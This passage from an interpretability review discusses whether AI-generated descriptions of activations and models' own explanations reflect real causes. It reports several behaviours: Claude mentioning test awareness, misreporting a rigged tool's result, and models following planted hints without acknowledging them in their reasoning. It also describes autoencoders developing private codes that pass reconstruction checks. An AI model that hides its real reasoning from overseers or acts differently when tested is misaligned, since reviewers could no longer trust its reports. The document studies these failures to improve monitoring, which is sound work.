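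The same gap appears in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on whether Claude recognizes that it is being tested. They checked descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6 in three ways. Mentions of being tested were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use, and tended to become less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. The mentions also rose or fell when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing. On seven of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions that mentioned being tested even though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

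These results are good evidence that the descriptions correspond to something real. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state representing artificial-sounding prompts or a benchmark's format could respond in the same way. The experiments mostly concern what causes the state, while a causal explanation of Claude's behaviour would also have to predict how that behaviour changes when somebody changes the state.

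### Accounts that identify an activation but can't rule out a false rival

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï tested whether descriptions can separate true claims from false ones. The experiment used an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and activations from 40 conversations. The reconstructor served as the judge. It turned each candidate account $c$ into an activation and scored it by

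$$\cos\big(AR(c),\,h\big),$$

which is higher when the angle to the real activation $h$ is smaller. This judge has an advantage over a human reader, because it trained with the verbalizer and can compare its guess with the real activation.

The descriptions identified the correct activation among the 40 in 95% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A second test compared each description with descriptions of eight other conversations, and the correct description ranked higher in all 320 comparisons.

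Another language model made harder rivals by changing a single claim in each description. For example, one rival replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and kept the other eight claims. The original description beat these rivals only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47–73%), which is compatible with guessing. Changing two or four claims didn't make the judge much better. The rivals still identified their own activation in 94.9% of cases, so the edits had not made them unreadable.

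On average, a rival account with one false claim raised the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while an account of a different conversation raised it by 23.86 degrees.

The geometry explains why the first number is so small. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees. If it moved directly away from the activation, the error would rise to 23.6 degrees. But the movement is at an angle of 87.8 degrees to the existing error, which is almost a right angle. If we treat the space as flat and the angle as exactly 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new error:

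$$\sqrt{22^2+1.6^2}\approx 22.06.$$

The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and in a space that large two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. So this is roughly what we would expect if the edit moved the reconstruction without regard to where the real activation is. With a more accurate reconstructor, the same edit would increase the error more. If the usual error were 2 degrees, for instance, a perpendicular step of 1.6 degrees would add about 0.56 degrees.

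Lightly paraphrasing a description without changing its meaning raised the reconstructor's error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as a false claim did. The reconstructor is therefore much more sensitive to how much of the wording changes than to whether the new wording is true.

The 60.2% figure is harder to interpret because Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's own description was true. Lek and colleagues found that training for reconstruction leads to more unsupported details in the descriptions. Where the original claim was false, the judge had to choose between two false claims. The angles don't depend on the description being true. The experiment also covered one autoencoder and only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, so it provides no evidence either way on claims about the model's plans or processing.

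### Training the target model so that claims can be checked

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a further problem with using reconstruction to check claims. Dingeto replaced individual claims with false alternatives and counted a claim as "grounded" if the reconstruction became clearly worse. Only about 2% of specific claims were grounded for an autoencoder released for Qwen-2.5-7B. This figure is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the activation contains.

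A grounded claim isn't necessarily true, though. Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on made-up stories whose facts were known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. For example, "mirror" could help identify an activation from a story with no mirror. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same descriptions, the share of these false claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

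Dingeto's solution, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. During training, small linear classifiers read one layer of the model and try to predict chosen facts about the text, such as which words it contains. The model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}},$$

where $w$ sets how much the second task counts. This pushes the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. An auditor can then train a new probe and compare its output with the verbalizer's claims.

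With RECAP, a new probe on Pythia-160M, a small language model, scored a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without it. The probe still caught false claims after an adversary edited the descriptions to pass the reconstruction test. The improvement applies only to facts chosen in advance, and these become less readable if later training leaves out the classifiers.

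RECAP therefore lets researchers check some claims about what an activation contains, but it doesn't show that those contents cause the model's behaviour. Dingeto acknowledges that a model can store a fact without using it, and found that replacing the activation at the layer in question barely changed the model's behaviour (an effect of about 0.003).

### Steering with an edited description

The best evidence linking generated descriptions to causes comes from experiments that edit them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit as a likely ending.

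The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, so that "carrot" became "cheese" and "habit" became "house". They then ran the original description $z$ and the edited description $z'$ through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model:

$$\Delta=AR(z')-AR(z),\qquad h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

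Here $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation. Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried *direct patching*, which replaces the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when they applied the autoencoder to the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

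A second experiment avoids the objection that putting the word "mouse" into the description simply makes the model more likely to write "mouse". A system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited five descriptions of an activation in the system prompt, changing "reward" to "penalty", and steered with the average difference this made. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit didn't ask for an odd number, the researchers see this as evidence that the description captured a belief that came before the choice.

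This is a good result, but the behaviour was fragile. It depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker interpretation, that the added vector works like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalized. In that case the experiment would show that the edited state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief.

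### How close this comes to an interchange intervention

Both experiments test much more than a reconstruction score does, because they change an internal state and check a predicted output. The table compares the two methods to an interchange intervention.

| | Interchange intervention | Steering with an edit | Direct patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the new value comes from | A real run on a source input | The difference between two reconstructions | The reconstruction of an edited text |
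| What happens to the old value | The new one replaces it | It stays, with a vector added | The new activation replaces all of it |
| Strength | Fixed by the source | Chosen by the experimenter | Fixed by the original activation's length |
| What the experimenter predicts | An output for each pair of inputs | A change in one direction | A particular change of output |

The free choice of strength matters because a strong enough steering vector can produce the right answer through an unusual computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied two tasks where steering worked well: changing verbs to the past tense and translating English into Spanish. Their vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's natural activations with and without a clear set of examples. At their natural size,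 the vectors did very little, and copying the natural activation at that one layer was also ineffective. The steering therefore worked without recreating the model's normal state at that layer.

Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern in the rhyme experiment, where steering worked but replacement didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be more important at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was inaccurate. The success on Haiku 3.5 supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

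Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained language models to track a state through a series of moves, then changed the internal representation of the current state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which could not have happened if the edit only promoted one particular answer.

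We can apply the same idea to the reward experiment by keeping the edit and changing the question. After steering from "reward" to "penalty", an experimenter could ask Claude which numbers the function penalizes. Claude should answer "even" if the edit changed how it represents the reward, but we might expect "odd" if the edit only pushed it towards odd numbers.

The existing experiments also lack a control with handwritten text. An experimenter could write "the poem will end with rabbit" and "the poem will end with mouse" without consulting the verbalizer, then steer with the difference between the two sentences' reconstructions. If this worked just as well, the rhyme experiment would show that the reconstructor is good at turning text into steering vectors, but would add little support for the verbalizer's description of the original activation.

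The later experiment in *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) also lacks this control, as its author acknowledges. Vitenko trained an autoencoder on a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, and used it to describe the model's activations at points where the model was about to question its own work. Vitenko then replaced the predicted doubt in the descriptions with a continuation of the solution and averaged the resulting activation differences from 35 such points. The averaged vector also worked on other problems. On a standard set of school maths problems, it shortened the model's output by 45.8% and reduced accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

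The opposite edit, adding a prediction of doubt to the descriptions, gave a vector that did not produce more paragraphs of doubt, although reversing the first vector did. If a description correctly names a variable that controls doubt, editing the description in either direction should have the predicted effect. Poor reconstruction may have caused the failure, since Vitenko's autoencoder had an FVE of only 0.304 on reasoning text, but the result still shows that one successful edit is not enough to confirm the account.

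Šekrst and Geld propose checking descriptions by editing one clause at a time. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score gives that clause no support. If it does, the experimenter can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts. This would be an improvement because the check could refute the clause.

Small edits make it difficult, however. Two activations of the same length that are 1.6 degrees apart differ by only about 3% of that length. With $\alpha=0.5$, the steering formula would enlarge that difference, and any errors in it, about 18 times. The rabbit edit changed dozens of words, so the difference it produced was probably much larger before scaling.

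The obvious next step for the rhyme is to take the replacement activation from a real poem that Claude is about to end with "mouse". The effect of this ordinary interchange intervention could then be compared with the effect of editing the description. The experimenter should also change other claims in the description, such as that the poem is for children, and check that the rhyme stays the same. Direct patching on Haiku 3.5 comes closest to this standard, but it replaced the whole activation, so it doesn't show which part of the description was responsible for the effect.

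### The tool result as a causal model

The misreported tool result shows what it takes to turn a generated story into a testable explanation. A rigged tool returned 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that Claude had looked back at a number it had already calculated instead of the tool's result.

Let $Q$ be the problem, $f(Q)$ its correct answer, $K$ the number Claude calculates in advance, $T$ the tool's result and $R$ the number in the reply. The story is then

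$$K=f(Q),\qquad R=K.$$

The attribution graph, the researchers' diagram of the features they traced, supports the first equation because features for "ends with 91" were active while Claude was reading the problem. It only partly supports the second, because the tool's number also influenced the reply, so "instead of the tool's result" seems too strong.

The descriptions also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where Claude gave the wrong report of the tool's result. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That adds another possible variable, $M$, which is 1 if $K$ and $T$ match and 0 if they don't. There are then at least four accounts to compare:

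- **Stored answer:** Claude reports $K$ and ignores $T$.
- **Competition:** $K$ and $T$ both influence the reply, and Claude reports the one with more support, which here is $K$.
- **Recalculation:** Claude ignores both numbers and works out $f(Q)$ again when it writes the reply.
- **Noticed discrepancy:** Claude reports $T$ if $M=1$ and $K$ if $M=0$.

The easiest experiment is to make the tool return a different wrong number, such as 735. But all four accounts predict that Claude will still report 491, as long as its own answer has more support than the tool's, so distinguishing them requires changing the internal variables.

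We propose the following test. The base is the original run, in which the answer is 491 and the tool's result is 492. In the first swap, the experimenter copies only $K$ from a source run on a problem of the same form whose answer is 368. In the second, the experimenter copies only $M$ from a source run in which the tool returned the correct answer. In a third condition, the experimenter erases $K$, for example by replacing it with its average over many problems.

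| Account | Reply with $K$ from the source | Reply with $M$ from the source | Reply with $K$ erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 368 | 491 | No reliable answer |
| Competition | 368 | 491 | 492 |
| Recalculation | 491 | 491 | 491 |
| Noticed discrepancy | 368 | 492 | Unclear |

Copying $K$ without also copying the problem is difficult. The features for 91 were active on the problem's tokens, so the activations there probably hold the numbers in the problem as well. If the experimenter swaps whole activations, Claude could answer 368 because it is now solving the source problem. The experimenter should therefore use distributed alignment search to look for a subspace that holds only the answer, fitting it on one set of problems and testing it on another. As a check, they could ask Claude to repeat the problem after the swap. If the swap copied only the answer, Claude should repeat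 the base problem but report the source problem's answer.

The graph contains features for the last two digits, but Claude may store the hundreds digit elsewhere, since it seems to handle the parts of 36 + 59 separately. Swapping the subspace might then produce 468, which would mean that the account is broadly right but needs more than one variable for the stored answer.

The experimenter would also have to write down the predictions beforehand and repeat the swaps on several hundred problems, with random subspaces as a control. If swapping $M$ then left the reply unchanged while swapping $K$ changed it as predicted, Claude might still have noticed the discrepancy, but there would be no evidence that noticing it affected the number Claude reported.

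## Testing a model's own account of its reasoning

Language models also describe their own reasoning. They may do this before answering, in step-by-step text called a *chain of thought*, or afterwards when asked to explain, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. Researchers call such an account *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process behind the answer. This definition combines several claims that need different evidence.

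### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the sentence "An expert thinks the answer is C". A model writes a few steps of reasoning and answers C. When the user asks why, it replies that it worked through the steps and gave some weight to the expert. The table lists each claim in this reply separately.

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The expert's opinion influenced the answer | Remove or change the opinion on many questions, and compare how often the model answers C |
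| The model used the written steps to reach the answer | Change the content of a step, and check whether the model gives the answer that the new step implies |
| The model consulted the cause of its answer when it wrote the explanation | Keep the answer fixed, change the internal state that carries the expert's opinion, and check whether the explanation changes to match |

One of these claims can be true when another is false. A model that always mentions the expert would be right whenever the opinion mattered, but it would give the same explanation when the opinion made no difference. Another model might use its written steps to reach its answer but never mention the expert, even though the expert's opinion led it to write steps that favour C.

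### Planted hints and edited steps

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted hints in prompts to test whether models report what influenced them. The models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models use their written steps. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded the text or replaced it with meaningless symbols, and checked whether the answer changed. The results suggested that the reasoning may not be faithful, especially in larger models.

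Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before they answer, but these models also often fail to mention hints they used. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Rates like this depend on who or what decides whether a response acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three automated methods, and the share counted as faithful varied by 12.9 percentage points. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance.

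Hints are also an easy case. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) points out that a hint comes from outside the model and is either present or absent. Someone monitoring a model in practice may instead want to know how much it relied on its own memory and how much on a document that contradicts that memory.

If a hint changed a model's answer and the model's explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. But mentioning the hint is only weak evidence that the explanation is based on what caused the answer, because the model could have inferred from the prompt alone that the hint mattered.

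### When the task needs the written steps

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) for the view that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. One reason to expect this is that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can compute before it writes the next token. It can go further by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, which makes the text part of the computation, as when a person does long division on paper. On an easy question, the model may not need the text. The same paper cites a 2026 finding by Boppana and colleagues that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

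Jia and Mu tested how much the written steps matter on tasks of different difficulty. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then followed the mistake to a wrong answer.

| Model | School maths | Factual and academic knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
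| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Before any editing, Gemma answered 87% of the maths questions, 75% of the knowledge questions and 58% of the reasoning questions correctly, so it followed mistakes more often on tasks where it was less accurate. The knowledge questions all have the same format, but the rate at which Gemma followed mistakes in them ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

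DeepSeek's model, the only one of the three that its developers specialised for reasoning, followed mistakes much less often than the other two. Its accuracy was 52% on the knowledge questions, 39% on maths and 20% on hard reasoning, and it followed mistakes more often as its accuracy fell. These figures from Jia and Mu suggest that the model's results follow the order of its accuracy, although Jia and Mu say they don't.

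The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Two people who checked a random sample put the rate for hard reasoning at 24%. The automatic labels had given 44% because the scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. The two checkers still found lower rates for knowledge (15%) and school maths (0%).

The meaning of the effect is also unclear. The planted mistake was a changed number or operation in the maths problems, but in the other two tasks it was a misleading statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct. A model that is unsure of the answer might defer to such a statement as it would to a hint. Deference would produce higher rates on harder tasks even if the model had never used its original steps.

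A comparison that changed only numbers is better evidence. The rate rose from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems, which is hard to explain as deference to a stated conclusion. With misleading statements instead of changed numbers, the rate on the harder problems was only 18.6%. In Jia and Mu's statistical analysis, difficulty accounts for nearly all of the explained variation, but the kind of mistake clearly mattered too for these problems.

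Low rates are also ambiguous, because a model that reaches the right answer despite a planted mistake may have ignored its reasoning, or read the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu had a language model sort 15,336 such cases, and the share it labelled as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded its instructions.

### Changing the state behind a step

A model can pass these behavioural tests without having reasoned in the way its text describes. Editing a step changes the input for everything that follows, so a changed answer shows that the model read the edited text, but not how it arrived at the original step. For example, a model could settle on an answer immediately, write steps that lead to it and copy its final answer from the last step. Editing that step would change the final answer, even though the model had settled on the original answer before writing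 any steps.

Editing a reasoning step can also affect a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the step's content. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change a model's behaviour. The content still made a modest difference when the researchers compared partial reasoning with neutral filler text.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, left the text alone and changed the model's internal state at the point where it wrote a step. They also ran the usual text-editing test on the same items. Each prompt lists facts about invented names, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six of them. Suppose the prompt contains these facts:

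- The guide of Tavo is Resh.
- The rival of Resh is Grunkum.
- The rival of Dalf is Pilo.

The model has to name the rival of Tavo's guide. It writes "Step 1: Resh" and "Step 2: Grunkum", then answers "Grunkum". In a separate source run, the prompt says that Tavo's guide is Dalf, so the model writes "Dalf" in step 1. The experimenters copy the activations at "Dalf" into the original run at the position of "Resh". If the rest of the computation uses the copied activations, the model should now answer "Pilo", the name of Dalf's rival.

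This is an interchange intervention on the model's own reasoning. The visible text still reads "Resh", and no fact in the original prompt leads from Tavo to Pilo, so an answer of Pilo would be specific evidence that the step's internal state carries its content forward.

In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of 851 such swaps at layer 8 of 36 produced the predicted answer. Copying the same activations to an unrelated position produced it about 11% of the time, and swapping after the model had given its answer never did. So on this task, most of the written steps are part of the computation.

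The text-editing test gave a higher score, 88.2%. The two tests disagreed on 125 of the items they shared. In 111 of these, only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 only the swap did. The gap between the scores was largest on the easiest items. It was 20 percentage points for chains of two facts and 7 points for chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model's steps matter, and that researchers should treat its scores as upper bounds.

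The swap may also understate the share of steps that matter. Copying activations at layer 8 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later tokens can still get "Resh" from those layers. Even when the researchers swapped the activations of the relevant fact in the prompt as a control, the model gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time, although the answer certainly depends on that fact. If 83% is the most a swap can achieve, about 5 of the 11 points between the two tests don't measure faithfulness. The true share is probably between the two scores.

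The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8% with swaps and 67.6% with text edits. Its swap score fell from 68% on chains of two facts to 30% on chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that a weaker model's steps become decorative as the problem gets harder, the opposite of what the view about necessary reasoning predicts.

Another explanation is that the model used the swapped state but then made a mistake. To reach the predicted answer on a chain of six, it may have to look up five more facts correctly. If it got each one right 90% of the time, it would succeed in $0.9^5\approx 59\%$ of cases. Text edits on the longest chains also scored below 50%, which fits this explanation. Qwen3-4B scored between 75% and 79% at every length, so reliance on the written steps did not grow with chain length in either model.

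The results best fit a suggestion by Levy and colleagues (2025), cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, to think of a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state". On this view, the text stores values the model needs later, whether or not a reader can learn from it why the model reached them.

### Comparing the internals of an answer and its explanation

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) compared the internal states behind a model's answer with those behind the explanation it writes afterwards.

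1. Run the model on a question, then replace a few words so that the answer should change.
2. Run the altered question again, restoring the original activation at one token and one layer, and record how much of the original answer's probability returns.
3. Repeat this for the other tokens and layers, which gives a map $C_a$ of where the answer comes from.
4. Make a second map, $C_e$, for the explanation, by averaging over its tokens.

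The score is the cosine similarity of the two maps:

$$\mathrm{CaF}=\frac{C_a\cdot C_e}{\lVert C_a\rVert\,\lVert C_e\rVert}.$$

It is close to 1 when the answer and the explanation depend on the same places to the same relative degree.

The researchers also ran a behavioural test, in which they inserted an adjective or adverb that changed the model's answer and checked whether its explanation mentioned the word. They used six Gemma-2 models and three tasks. In all nine comparisons, chat models scored higher on both tests than the corresponding models without chat training. But the two tests sometimes ranked other pairs of models in opposite orders.

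| Task | Model | Behavioural score | CaF × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2B, chat | 56 | 11 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 27B, no chat training | 13 | 34 |
| Which statement makes no sense? | 2B, chat | 28 | 44 |
| Which statement makes no sense? | 9B, chat | 78 | 40 |

The two scales measure different things, so scores of 56 and 11 don't conflict by themselves. But the rankings conflict on the first task, where the small chat model does better on the behavioural test and the large one does better on the internal test.

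An explanation can have a high CaF score and still be false, because the score measures where the explanation comes from, not whether its content is true. A false account of how a model added two numbers would presumably depend on the tokens for those numbers, just as a true one would, and might depend on them at the same layers.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers compared a direct answer with one that follows a chain of thought. A model answered each question in both ways, and a sparse autoencoder identified the features active just as it was about to answer. Let $S$ be the set of features active in both runs, $a_i$ the strength of feature $i$ in the direct run and $d_i$ its direction. The researchers removed the shared features from the direct run's activation $r$ and measured the fall in the probability of the model's answer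 $\hat y$:

$$r'=r-\sum_{i\in S}a_i d_i,\qquad \Delta p=P(\hat y\mid r)-P(\hat y\mid r').$$

For Qwen3-8B on a set of logic questions, removing the features lowered the probability by 0.64 on average across layers. Removing other features, matched for number or for the size of the change, lowered it by only 0.14–0.17. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, the average fall was 0.15. Across the five models and four datasets, the average fall ranged from 0.04 to 0.92.

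Measuring the overlap alone would have been misleading. When the two runs' features overlapped more than usual, the chance of a larger-than-usual $\Delta p$ was only 8% higher than the baseline.

The shared features seem to matter to the direct answer, but this is not evidence that the model used its written steps. Wang and colleagues tested only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and these are the questions where it needed the written steps least.

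The shared features might also represent only the chosen answer. To check this, the researchers excluded the features that respond to an answer letter on its own, and the result hardly changed. But a model may represent "the answer is B" differently from an isolated letter B, so the check doesn't fully rule this out.

Wang and colleagues also compared $\Delta p$ with text-editing tests like Lanham and colleagues', using Llama on the logic questions. The correlation was about 0.10, so a chain of thought that did well on one kind of test was barely more likely to do well on the other. They see this as a sign that the tests measure different properties. That seems right, because editing the text tests whether the answer depends on it, while $\Delta p$ tests whether the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the text. Neither test can therefore be used as ground truth for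 the other.

### Whether an explanation consults the cause

None of these experiments tests whether a model draws on the cause of its answer when it explains itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tried to test this using a cause whose effect was already known. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Models choose that option about 22% of the time without the sentence, so Eftekharizadeh counted only the increase. Over 2,116 questions, the sentence raised the rate by 64–68 percentage points in three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

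The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Their explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4–6.4% of cases, and these mentions don't always credit the expert for the answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when it had resisted the opinion (16.7% of explanations) than when it had followed it (3.1%).

The other explanations do not mention the expert's opinion. The model may write them without using the opinion at all, or the opinion may shape them without appearing in the text. Both possibilities would produce the same transcripts, so no number of transcripts can show which is true.

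To examine the model's internal computation, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer at X and compared prompts in which the expert names X with prompts in which the expert names another wrong option, X′. Researchers often offer three kinds of evidence that a computation uses a variable: a few components account for most of the effect, activations copied from another run change the output, or a direction in the activations predicts the variable. Each of these measures can be high for a reason unrelated to the variable.

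Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes a *variable-specific evidence standard*. The researcher repeats each test with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about which option the expert named. Only the difference counts:

$$\text{specificity}=\Delta(I_C)-\Delta(I_0).$$

Here $I_C$ is the intervention on the expert's opinion and $I_0$ is the control. In the main test, $\Delta$ is the shift in the explanation's next-word probabilities, divided by the shift caused by changing the opinion in the prompt.

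The table shows why the controls matter.

| Evidence | Result that looks positive | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry the effect | The top components had 1.85 times the effect of random ones | This was below the factor of 2 that the standard required |
| Copied activations change the explanation | Activations from the run that produced the answer caused a shift of 0.194 | Activations from a run with the other opinion caused a shift of 0.189 |
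| A direction predicts the opinion | It explained 94–97% of the relevant variation | In the model with the largest effect, a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of it |

The copied activations changed the explanation by almost the same amount whichever option the expert had named. An experimenter who reported only the 0.194 could easily have mistaken it for proof that the explanation uses the opinion.

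Removing the direction had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where it was only 0.28% of the shift from changing the opinion in the prompt. That was still clearly larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to resemble the model's activations, so it would have passed the usual control. The scrambled-label control is stricter because its direction is fitted by the same procedure, and the main difference is that the labels are wrong.

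Eftekharizadeh set the rules for a pass before looking at the test data. The effect must be distinguishable from zero, the control's own effect must lie within ±0.10, and the control must reproduce less than half of the effect:

$$R=\frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}<0.5,$$

where $\theta$ is the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ that of the control. The whole uncertainty range for $R$ has to lie below 0.5, not just the best estimate.

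None of the three models passed. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the experimenter replaced the direction's value with its value under the other opinion, but the effect was about 0.05% of the natural shift. The edit was roughly 3 times as large as the edit with scrambled labels and 12 times as large as the edit along a random direction, and a larger edit may have a larger effect whatever it represents. Switching the expert's choice from X to X′ also makes the expert disagree with the answer, so the model may have responded to the disagreement rather than to the particular option.

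Results from the same model show why it helps to set the rules in advance. Removing the direction had a small effect, distinguishable from zero, on the data that Eftekharizadeh used to make design choices, but the effect disappeared on the test data.

Jia and Mu found a similar gap between predicting behaviour and controlling it. A probe on Gemma's activations predicted with 86% accuracy whether the model would follow a planted mistake. Steering along a single direction from a similar probe never changed what the model did, and steering along eight directions at once changed it in only 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the mistake.

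Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the evidence does not establish that the explanations use the expert's opinion. This caution is appropriate because the main interventions were narrow. They changed one direction at one token, in layer 2 or 3 where the paper gives the layer, and left the sentence about the expert in the prompt. The models could therefore still attend to that sentence when generating explanations.

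## Whether AI-written explanations can be made to meet the criterion

AI systems can already write explanations precise enough to test as causal models. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents small transformers and asked them to explain what each part did. One transformer reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For (c, x, a), the output is (0, 1/2, 1/3). An agent proposed that a block of neurons in the first layer is a yes-or-no detector for "x".

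We can write this account as a causal model in which $I_j$ is the detector's value at position $j$ and $y_i$ is the output at position $i$:

$$I_j=[\text{letter } j \text{ is x}],\qquad y_i=\frac{I_1+\dots+I_i}{i}.$$

The agent planned to swap the block's activations between "x" and other letters and check that the outputs changed as if the letters had changed. For example, if the block's state for "x" replaces its state for "a", the output should become (0, 1/2, 2/3).

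Causal abstraction relates a network to a high-level model, regardless of who wrote that model or how they arrived at it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) separates hypothesizing a causal model from verifying it, and a language model can do the hypothesizing. If its explanation is precise enough for someone to rewrite as a causal model with an alignment map, and that model passes verification, the explanation meets the criterion as a researcher's would.

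This argument seems sound, but it shows only that AI-written explanations can meet the criterion. Critics can still doubt that these explanations will be exact enough, short enough or based on the network at all.

### What the translation adds and leaves out

A researcher has to make a vague sentence precise before testing it. For example, "The network compares the objects and then compares the results" could be interpreted as either the pairwise model or its rival. If the researcher picks the pairwise model and it passes, the test supports the researcher's version, not the original sentence.

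The remedy is to accept an explanation only after it has been translated into a causal model, or to have the AI system write the causal model directly. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) converts a model's written reasoning into a program and intervenes on the program's steps. These interventions can show whether the conclusion depends on the steps as written, but the network may have reached its answer in another way.

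A translation can also leave out part of a claim. In another of Khan and colleagues' examples, the network labels each word as spam or not. An agent claimed that a block of neurons detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to change the block's activations at spam words and to neutralize one neuron. Neither change would test whether earlier words matter. The block actually checks each word separately, so the experiment could have succeeded even though that part of the claim was false. Keeping the spam word the same and changing the words before it would have tested the whole claim.

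Such gaps were common. Human raters scored the agents' test plans for 17 components on a scale from 0 (no real test) to 2 (a full test). The average score was 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 for Qwen3-Coder, a smaller open model.

### What readable text can express

Some of a network's structure may have no readable description. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked at how much of it does, for attention heads. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where a head attends on sample texts, and asked for a Python program that predicts this from the text alone. They scored each program by comparing the real attention weights $A_{ij}$ with the predicted weights $\hat A_{ij}$:

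$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}.$$

If a head divides its attention 80–20 between two words and the program predicts 100–0, the score is $0.8/1.2\approx 67\%$. The average score with the best available program for each head was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, while BERT's heads were harder to describe.

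For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, a program Claude had written for a different head scored higher than the one it had written for that head. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because the best program was chosen from many, but the average gain was 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama. So Claude often missed a readable description that fitted the head better, and a poor description is weak evidence that no good one is possible.

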